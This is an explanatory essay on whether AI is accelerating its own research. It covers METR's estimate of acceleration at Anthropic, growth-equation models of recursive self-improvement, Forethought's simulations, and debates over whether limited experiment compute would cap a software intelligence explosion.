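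Anthropic has tried to test this kind of judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether Claude's next step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

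These results do not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when people went wrong. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be most helpful as a check on a researcher who is stuck. To direct a project, it would also have to recognise when the current plan was good.

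Experiments also limit the pace of progress, because they need computing power as well as labour. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power by then, so the increase can't all be due to its agents. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

Anthropic replies to the argument about judgement that AI research rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is good at this. Even if Claude never learned to choose research problems well, each researcher could direct much more work. This is a reasonable case for large gains, although the time people need to direct the work and judge the results would still limit the pace.

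### The pace of progress as a whole

METR's estimate includes the effects of all these delays, because it starts from how fast finished models improve. Between 12 August and 29 October, its researchers examined data on training and computing power, saw results for unreleased models and interviewed staff. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts benchmark scores on a single scale.

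The 1.9-fold rise on the index has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae reports that METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers this estimate very uncertain too. If both central estimates are right, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

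Earlier in the year, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI had begun to accelerate its own development. Mythos was a single data point, and could instead have been explained by an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic might not be able to sustain. METR, which had more models to examine, rejected this explanation.

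Many of the extra data points came from unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks these models rule out the view that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress. He says someone who looked only at released models could still argue for that view, though he found it unconvincing even before METR's report.

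Anthropic's estimates had been a little lower. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks, gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR says its figure is higher because it includes the newer models. According to Mowshowitz, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given a figure of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. The estimates are close, so the main disagreement is about how to interpret them.

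METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to her to have crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

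There are good reasons to be cautious about METR's estimate. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI does best on these tasks, so the index may overstate how much the models have improved in general. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal rate look like an acceleration. The investigation covered only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google has accelerated by the same amount.

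Outsiders also have to take much of the result on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they do give it access to their models.

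Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that the team found an acceleration because they were looking for one. McCandlish, who has seen the missing evidence, says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research.

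METR's interviewees said that AI advances research mainly by assisting people, and McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. However, it has little confidence in this finding, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

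None of these measurements settles how much faster research will become as models improve. In a note on their paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, two METR researchers call this the most uncertain part of the feedback loop. METR has published a list of the data that AI companies could release to help economists estimate it.

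## Would AI research speed itself up with a fixed number of chips?

AI companies have improved their software while buying far more chips, so their record doesn't show what better software could achieve alone. To isolate the software feedback loop, researchers imagine a company where AI systems do all the AI research and the number of chips never grows. Progress then accelerates only if better software enlarges the AI workforce fast enough to make up for further improvements getting harder to find.

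### The condition for acceleration

Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and t is time, so dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves. E is the effective amount of research labour, whether from people or AI systems. The Greek letters are numbers that researchers estimate from historical data.

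λ (lambda) measures the benefit of adding more researchers at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. If they duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1.

β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the percentage growth rate, g:

g = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the research staff stays the same size, the software's percentage rate of improvement falls by half once the software is twice as good. If β is 0.5, the rate falls by about 30%.

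To keep the growth rate constant, the numerator has to grow as fast as the denominator. Each doubling of A multiplies the denominator by 2^β, so research labour has to double β/λ times. Each doubling of research labour therefore produces λ/β doublings of software quality. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

Full automation changes the equation because the software now supplies the labour. On a fixed number of chips, the AI workforce grows in proportion to the software's efficiency, so E equals k × A, where k is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the equation gives:

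g = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The first part, k^λ, never changes. If λ is larger than β, the second part grows with A, so each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, each improvement lowers the growth rate. If β is positive, λ is larger than β exactly when r is larger than 1.

The table gives three invented examples in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

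| β | r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 | Progress slows |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Growth is exponential |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 | Progress accelerates |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that machines that can design better machines wouldn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. Good had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from such machines. In the first row of the table, AI designs better AI every time, but progress still slows down.

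The weakest step in the derivation is making E proportional to A. This is easy to justify when software needs less compute to run, because the company can run more copies. Other improvements make the system more capable, and whether E stays proportional to A then depends on how many ordinary researchers a more capable system is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion in this case too, but they call the assumption potentially questionable.

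### Estimates from three fields

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who made separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error) and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. They measured software quality by training efficiency, which rises when a model can be trained to the same performance with less computing power. If the number of authors doubles while training efficiency doubles one and a half times, r is 1.5.

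Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, from 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and from 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the interval for language models excludes a loop that slows down. Overall, the estimates favour acceleration but do not rule out a slowdown.

### How soon progress could become ten times faster

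Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

The first doubling takes 4.5 months, because recent software improvements have doubled training efficiency about that often. The next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. The pace rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

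This calculation assumes that r stays the same and that no other bottleneck appears. It can't hold much beyond those 17 months, because the equation reaches infinity after about 19. The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any sudden gain when AI takes over the research.

The timetable also depends on λ, even if r stays the same. A λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the duplicated work that Chan and colleagues list among the frictions. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses 0.6. With that value and the same r, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold increase would take about three years. The software would also have to become about a million times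 better in that time, compared with about 500 times in the original example. So the acceleration could be fairly slow even if the historical estimates of r are correct.

### A simulation with a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems that are just as capable and think 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour, but its software progress speeds up by much less than 900 times, because much of the new labour works in parallel and all of it shares the same computing power for experiments. In a simple version of the model, the extra copies make progress 2.8 times as fast and the faster thinking multiplies that by another 5.5, for a total speedup of about 15 times.

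Forethought uses a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. For r, it uses the median of 1.2 and the wide range that Davidson and colleagues gave for the software loop. The simulation draws values from these ranges many times and records how much progress follows. The table shows the results.

| Amount of AI progress | Chance that it takes one year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
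|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60% and 20% and warns against trusting more than one digit. A year's worth of progress means what software and chips together have recently produced in a year. Forethought assumes that each has contributed half, so with no new chips, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements. For comparison, AI developers took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT.

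The explosion ends in this model because software has a ceiling. Each time the software doubles in quality, r falls by the same amount, until it reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops. The acceleration ends earlier, when r falls below 1. Measured in orders of magnitude, this happens a sixth of the way to the ceiling if r begins at 1.2, and more than halfway if r begins at 2.4.

Forethought places the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated system. This estimate is largely a guess based on the human brain. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections, but at one piece of data a second for 30 years, it would learn from only about 10^9 pieces. AI developers have found that models learn most efficiently from far more data relative to their size. If the same rule applied to brains, a model could match one with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation, but nobody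 knows whether it does. Returns might also fall long before the ceiling, for instance if large improvements needed experiments that the company didn't have enough chips to run.

These percentages apply only if AI takes over all AI research and nobody pauses the work for safety checks, for legal review or to understand what is happening. Forecasts without those conditions are lower. In an August 2025 METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) gave it 8%.

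### How much depends on the first jump

The simulation models a feedback loop, but its main results depend mostly on the initial jump in speed. If r were exactly 1 and there were no ceiling, progress would stay at the pace set by that jump. A sixfold jump in software progress would then produce three years of AI progress in one year, and Forethought's range gives about a 60% chance of a jump at least that large. Ten years of progress in one year would take a jump of at least 20-fold, which has about a 17% chance. Both probabilities are almost the same as in the full simulation, presumably because the runs that accelerate roughly balance the runs that slow down.

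The size of the jump therefore matters at least as much as r, and the evidence for it is weaker. Part of that evidence comes from a survey of five AI researchers. Their estimates of the total effect of such a workforce implied that software would improve about 10 times as fast, but their separate estimates for each source of the speed-up implied 28 times as fast. Forethought's median is below both.

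The number of available AI workers makes some jump in research speed plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10^13 tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one test, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. That works out to about 20 million AI researchers, while the leading companies employ only thousands of people. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's systems.

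Because of this jump, automation could speed up research a great deal even if r were below 1. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* credits this point to Ryan Greenblatt. Suppose r is 0.7, with Forethought's median values for the jump and for the benefit of parallel labour. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled in quality every three months, or four times a year. After an eightfold jump, the first doubling would take only 11 days. Each later one would take about 9% longer than the last, but the software would still double about 15 times in the first year. More than two years would pass before progress slowed to its old pace. (This calculation keeps r at 0.7, and a nearby ceiling would shorten the effect.)

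If the company kept adding chips, as the calculator assumes, the gain could last. Before automation, research labour grows only as fast as the company hires people, but afterwards it grows with both the number of chips and the quality of the software. If computing power grew at the same rate as the human staff had, and AI labour were all that research needed, an r of 0.7 would eventually make software progress about 3.3 times as fast as before. Progress would slow again once the company stopped adding chips, so this acceleration would not be self-sustaining.

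Whether r is above or below 1 therefore matters less in the first year than later. Loops with r values of 0.9 and 1.1 would look much alike at first and diverge only after many more doublings.

### How reliable are the estimates of r?

Davidson and Houlden reached Forethought's estimate of 1.2 by starting from Epoch AI's figure for computer vision and making several large corrections for what the historical data leaves out. The result still looks close to the historical estimates.

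| Reason for the correction | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI cleverer | 2.8 |
| Developers can also improve a model after its main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no larger computers to explore | 1.7 |
| Some of the easy improvements will be gone by then | 1.2 |

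The correction for smarter AI has the largest effect. It is needed because the historical estimates measure training efficiency, while the feedback loop depends on the size of the AI workforce. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings in the number of AI researchers, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use a value of 2.

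Without this correction, the other steps would leave r at about 0.6, and the loop would slow down. Davidson and Houlden also estimate r separately from reductions in the cost of running AI alone, and get 1 to 2. But that estimate omits the three downward corrections at the end of the table, so it doesn't show that r would be above 1 with a fixed number of chips.

The true value of extra capability could also be much higher than 2. Chan and colleagues note that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If AI systems improved from mediocre to brilliant, measuring their contribution as a number of workers would greatly understate the gain. The best evidence would come from experiments that compare many copies of a weaker model with a few copies of a stronger one on real research problems.

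Growing computing power also makes the historical estimates hard to interpret. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power and fairly small gains with little. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may therefore have depended on larger computers, and it would slow if the number of chips stayed fixed.

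Efficiency gains that appear only at larger scales may be substantial. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months. OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it measured how much computing power a model needed to reach one fixed level of performance, a method that leaves out these gains. Davidson and Houlden use the difference to reduce r from 3 to 1.7. Researchers also disagree about how much a fixed supply of computing power for experiments would lower r.

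Author counts are a poor measure of research labour because fields borrow from each other. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, and a count of language researchers misses the people who developed it. This omission biases the estimate of r unless the counted and uncounted groups grew at the same rate. Suppose training efficiency doubled three times while the number of counted authors doubled twice, giving an estimated r of 1.5. If the total number of contributing researchers doubled only one and a half times, the true r would be 2. If the uncounted group grew faster than the counted one, the true r would be below 1.5.

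Other omissions suggest that r could be higher. Most estimates cover only a model's main training and leave out what developers gain afterwards from fine-tuning or better tools. AI researchers might also find ways to manage with less computing power, for example by predicting from small experiments what will work in large models.

More accurate measurements of the past still might not predict what a very large AI workforce would do. Economists developed these equations for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour many times over. Taken literally, the equations imply that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress instantly.

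### Is the loop already strong enough?

The condition r > 1 applies only after full automation, but people still do much of the work in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore derive a more general condition that can be tested now. They ask whether acceleration is self-sustaining, and avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for anything from ordinary feedback to fully autonomous research. They use "intelligence explosion" only for the mathematical case in which capabilities reach infinity at a finite date, a much stricter definition than Chan and colleagues use.

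In their condition, the product of three numbers has to be greater than 1:

- the returns to research effort
- the percentage rise in research effort when AI capabilities rise by 1%
- the percentage rise in AI capabilities when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

In the fully automated case, research effort rises by 1% whenever the software improves by 1%. The last two numbers then multiply to 1, and the condition becomes r > 1 again. At present, research effort responds less strongly because AI does only part of the work, so the loop could fail to sustain an acceleration even if r were above 1.

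To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that the efficiency of AI algorithms and total research effort (computing power as well as labour) have both been tripling every year, which gives returns of 1. Judging by past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For research effort to keep up, those 4.5 points would also have to double research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point. By this measure, Anthropic would meet the condition if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, made its research 15% more productive.

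Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. That is about what 9% per point gives when compounded over 16 points, but meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

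The true figure could well be below 9%, because staff probably exaggerated their gains and labour is only one input to research. The fourfold gain also came from users of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. The later 12-fold reports are too weak to show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the later points were probably worth more than the earlier ones. Improving a language model that still can't write working code adds almost nothing to research, while a small improvement to a good coding agent may let it take over a whole task. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. This measures use, not benefit, but OpenAI could have spent that computing power on experiments, so it presumably expected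 a good return.

The threshold is as uncertain as the 9%. The tripling estimate covers a model's main training, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold yearly gains that includes all the other improvements. If they used that figure and changed nothing else, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the loop would already have passed it. But if research effort has been growing faster than they assume, as the rise of coding agents suggests, the threshold would be higher. In a note on the paper, two METR researchers call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It is therefore weak evidence that the loop has not yet reached the threshold, and somewhat better evidence that the loop is close enough for a change in one uncertain estimate to reverse that conclusion.

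The recent acceleration at Anthropic doesn't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a measure much like an epidemic's reproduction number, which is the average number of new cases each case causes. If the measure for AI is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. This growth can begin before anyone notices faster progress, just as an epidemic can spread while there are still few cases. Progress can also be rapid while the measure is below 1, for example because a company is spending much more.

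Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration. If AI could improve only one of the processes that use computing power in training, the others would soon limit any further gain, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short acceleration a "growth spurt". They think such spurts are likely because AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others.

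An acceleration could also be limited to certain abilities. AI does best on work that a computer can check, so a company's loop might rapidly improve coding, mathematics and its own training methods, while the company's models improved at the old pace on work that is harder to test. This might not last, because the loop could eventually produce a way for models to learn from very little data, which would help with almost everything else.

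## Would a shortage of computing power for experiments stop it?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. A company with a million automated researchers could still make slow progress if they all had to share the chips that a few thousand people use now. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this one of the strongest objections to a software-only explosion, although he is mostly unconvinced by it. In his account of the sceptic's argument, clever planning can get more out of each experiment, but only up to a point. After that, new ideas keep getting harder to find and need more experiments, so progress on a fixed number of chips slows down.

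### How far labour can replace chips

Economists often describe this kind of problem with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute (the computing power spent on experiments) and L is research labour. All three are scaled to equal 1 today. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of research compute. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits Y, however much the other grows.

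If K stays at 1 and σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(½ + ½/L). Ten times as much labour makes progress 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. As L grows, the labour term shrinks towards zero but the compute term stays at ½, so even unlimited labour can only double the pace. For any σ below 1, the maximum speed-up is 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

The table shows how many times faster progress becomes with more labour and the same research compute.

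| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

A small change in σ makes an enormous difference in the last column but very little in the first, so the recent acceleration at Anthropic can't settle the dispute. If AI had multiplied the company's research labour by four, as its staff reported in March 2026, progress would be 1.6 times as fast with σ at 0.5 and twice as fast with σ at 1. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.3 to 3, which is consistent with both figures.

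### What a ceiling does to the feedback loop

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into the growth equation for AI software, in place of labour alone. They then ask when progress would keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips after AI had replaced human researchers. The answer depends on σ and on the returns to research effort, r:

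- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, just as it does when labour is the only input.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1 after being multiplied by labour's weight in the function. With equal weights, r would have to be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, progress accelerates indefinitely only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better.

The last condition is very demanding. If improvements got easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

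These are conditions for endless growth, so a σ slightly below 1 could still allow a great deal of progress. Suppose that a company suddenly had unlimited AI labour, that progress speeds up in proportion to research effort, and that each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate. With a ceiling of 32, the software would improve 32-fold before its growth rate fell back to today's, compared with twofold for a ceiling of 2.

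### Four laboratories and two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power. The data run from 2014 to 2024, though only DeepMind's cover the whole period. If a company minimizes its costs, it will buy more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and the size of that response gives σ. When σ is 1, halving the relative price of compute doubles the amount the company buys per employee, so the shares of its budget spent on staff and compute stay the same.

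Much of the data is incomplete. Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Financial statements give reliable wage figures for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job adverts, salary websites and news reports, assuming that salary makes up 40% of total pay. They priced compute at rental rates for the chips each company was probably using, and took training compute from Epoch AI's database of models.

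The weakest figure is the one for research compute. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

They fitted two models to these data. In the baseline model, the inputs are labour and research compute. In the frontier-experiments model, research compute is measured by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest training runs, so each experiment needs more compute as those runs grow. The table gives the estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

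| Data | Baseline model | Frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| All, with another measure of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

Including Whitfill and Wu's uncertainty about the data raises the main standard errors to 0.66 and 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

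The two models give opposite answers because they measure the price of an experiment differently. The baseline model uses the price of a calculation, which fell sharply relative to wages while companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. In that model, halving the price relative to wages goes with about six times as much compute per employee, which suggests that companies readily used chips in place of people. The other model uses the price of an experiment nearly as large as the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if they had no good replacement for them.

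There is some reason to doubt the baseline model, because adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the estimate. If the model were correct, the estimate should not have changed. The baseline result is also less stable than it looks. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is below the crucial threshold of 1. With equal weights, 0.89 would mean a ceiling of about 300 times today's pace, although the standard error is too large to distinguish it from 1.

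The frontier-experiments model has a more basic problem. In these data, research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes and the estimate of σ reflects only changes in staff numbers and prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot.

Better records might not fix this, because wages, training runs and staff numbers all rose while compute got cheaper. With 27 observations from four companies, it is hard to separate the effect of prices from everything else that was changing. Whitfill and Wu tried to do so by using local wage levels in place of the companies' own wages, but the two models still disagreed about as much as before, with estimates of 2.77 and 0.13.

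### Dividing the returns by three

Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, also calculated the effect of a fixed supply of research compute. They used the intermediate case, in which σ is 1, so more labour can always add to research output. The calculation needs a weight for each input, which in a competitive market should equal the input's share of spending, because companies would otherwise gain by buying more of one input and less of the other.

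In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute made up 59% of the total. Ho and Whitfill got about 75% when they counted only research staff and included their equity. They settled on two thirds, which leaves a third for labour. Doubling the AI workforce on the same chips would then increase total research effort by only 26%. The adjusted r is a third of the original, so the central estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the loop slows down.

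Forethought made a much smaller deduction for the same problem when it derived its own estimate of r, lowering r from 4 to 3. If it had divided by three at that step and kept the other steps the same, its final figure would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2. The assumption about how much compute matters is therefore enough to change whether Forethought's estimate implies acceleration.

Spending shares are an uncertain guide to that importance. A company that can't find enough good researchers, or can't train new ones quickly, may buy chips with money it would rather have spent on people. Compute's share would then exaggerate how much it contributes. But the $1 billion compute figure may be too low. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI spread its research compute costs over several years, and estimates it spent about $2 billion in 2024. With that figure and the same salaries, compute's share would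 be 74%, and r would fall by a factor of nearly four.

### Are factories a good guide?

Erdil and Barnett argue that a software explosion would soon run short of chips, using an estimate from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval (2014) found an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American factories. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that AI research could be different, but point out that inputs are often complementary elsewhere in the economy. With an elasticity of 0.7, they say, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

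Davidson isn't sure how that figure was reached, but the example of unlimited labour gives a similar one. With an elasticity of about 0.71, unlimited labour could speed up progress at most 5.7-fold. If each doubling of software quality then halves the growth rate, the pace is back to normal once software has improved 5.7-fold. That ceiling would also rule out the eightfold initial speed-up that Forethought uses as the median in its simulation.

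Davidson lists many reasons not to apply the factory estimate to AI. Economists usually measure these elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while an explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more. The assumed production function may not hold over such a range. Even if it does, we can learn little about the ceiling from a modest increase in labour, as the first column of the earlier table shows.

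Most of the economic estimates also cover short periods. Over longer periods, labour and capital seem to replace each other more easily, and the economist Charles Jones suggests this is because people invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, while an industry might take decades. This is plausible for planning and coding but less clear for training runs, since a new way of working would still have to produce reliable results from the same chips.

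Another weakness of the factory estimate is that it counts workers without allowing for how clever or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at their company were as good as the best one, instead of the median one. The median guess was six times as fast. If that is right, better researchers alone would raise the speed of progress above a ceiling of 5.7. But eight guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence.

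Davidson relies most on his judgement of how fast AI research could go with today's chips. Economists' estimates generally imply a ceiling between 2 and 100 times the current pace. He finds a ceiling below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, because unlimited researchers could save so much compute by designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, learning more from small models and making every piece of software run faster. A washing machine factory has few comparable opportunities. He therefore expects σ to be between about 0.83 and 1.

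Davidson adds that, within this range, compute would make little difference while AI labour was 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. That is true near 10 times, but at 1,000 times, progress would be 10 times as fast with σ at 0.83 and 32 times as fast with σ at 1. A company might therefore notice the shortage earlier than he suggests, though it would already be progressing very quickly.

### Must experiments grow with the models?

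Better software could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Forethought notes that past improvements in algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If this continued, the number of experiments would grow even if the number of chips did not.

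If each doubling of software quality doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments, it also doubles total research effort in the constant-elasticity function, whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration is then that r is above 1, and the shortage of chips no longer imposes a fixed ceiling.

This argument fails if experiments have to grow along with the most capable models. Suppose testing an idea takes 1% as much computing power as the largest training run. If the company uses its efficiency gains to train a more capable model on the same chips, the test still takes 1% as much chip time as that run. The company can then run only the same number of these tests however efficient its software becomes, so a low σ would limit progress.

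Davidson doubts that research depends so heavily on large experiments. He argues that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world can now run fewer experiments near that size. If these experiments were a true bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against a milder shortage, because growth in the number of researchers over the same period may have hidden the effect.

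*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, gives some evidence for the other side. It reports research by Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab, which found that the improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most computing power to find and validate. The transformer, whose advantage grows with computing power, fits this pattern. AI researchers limited to small experiments might make many discoveries but miss the most valuable ones.

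Davidson replies to such arguments that there are several routes to better AI and only one of them has to work. If small experiments were a poor guide to large models, researchers might make more progress by improving training data or giving finished models better tools. This is a fair objection to the production function, which treats all research as a single process. But the routes that need less compute may also have less room for improvement, and the company would need the compute-heavy ones again once the others stopped yielding progress.

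A fixed number of chips therefore seems unlikely to prevent progress from becoming several times faster, because even the elasticity estimated from manufacturing data would allow that. A much longer acceleration would probably require small experiments to remain useful as models improve. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. He calls these numbers very tentative and says it is hard to know whether he and Epoch AI really disagree about the outcome.

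### How laboratories divide their computing power

AI companies already spend most of their research and development compute on work other than training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts before listing in Hong Kong, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

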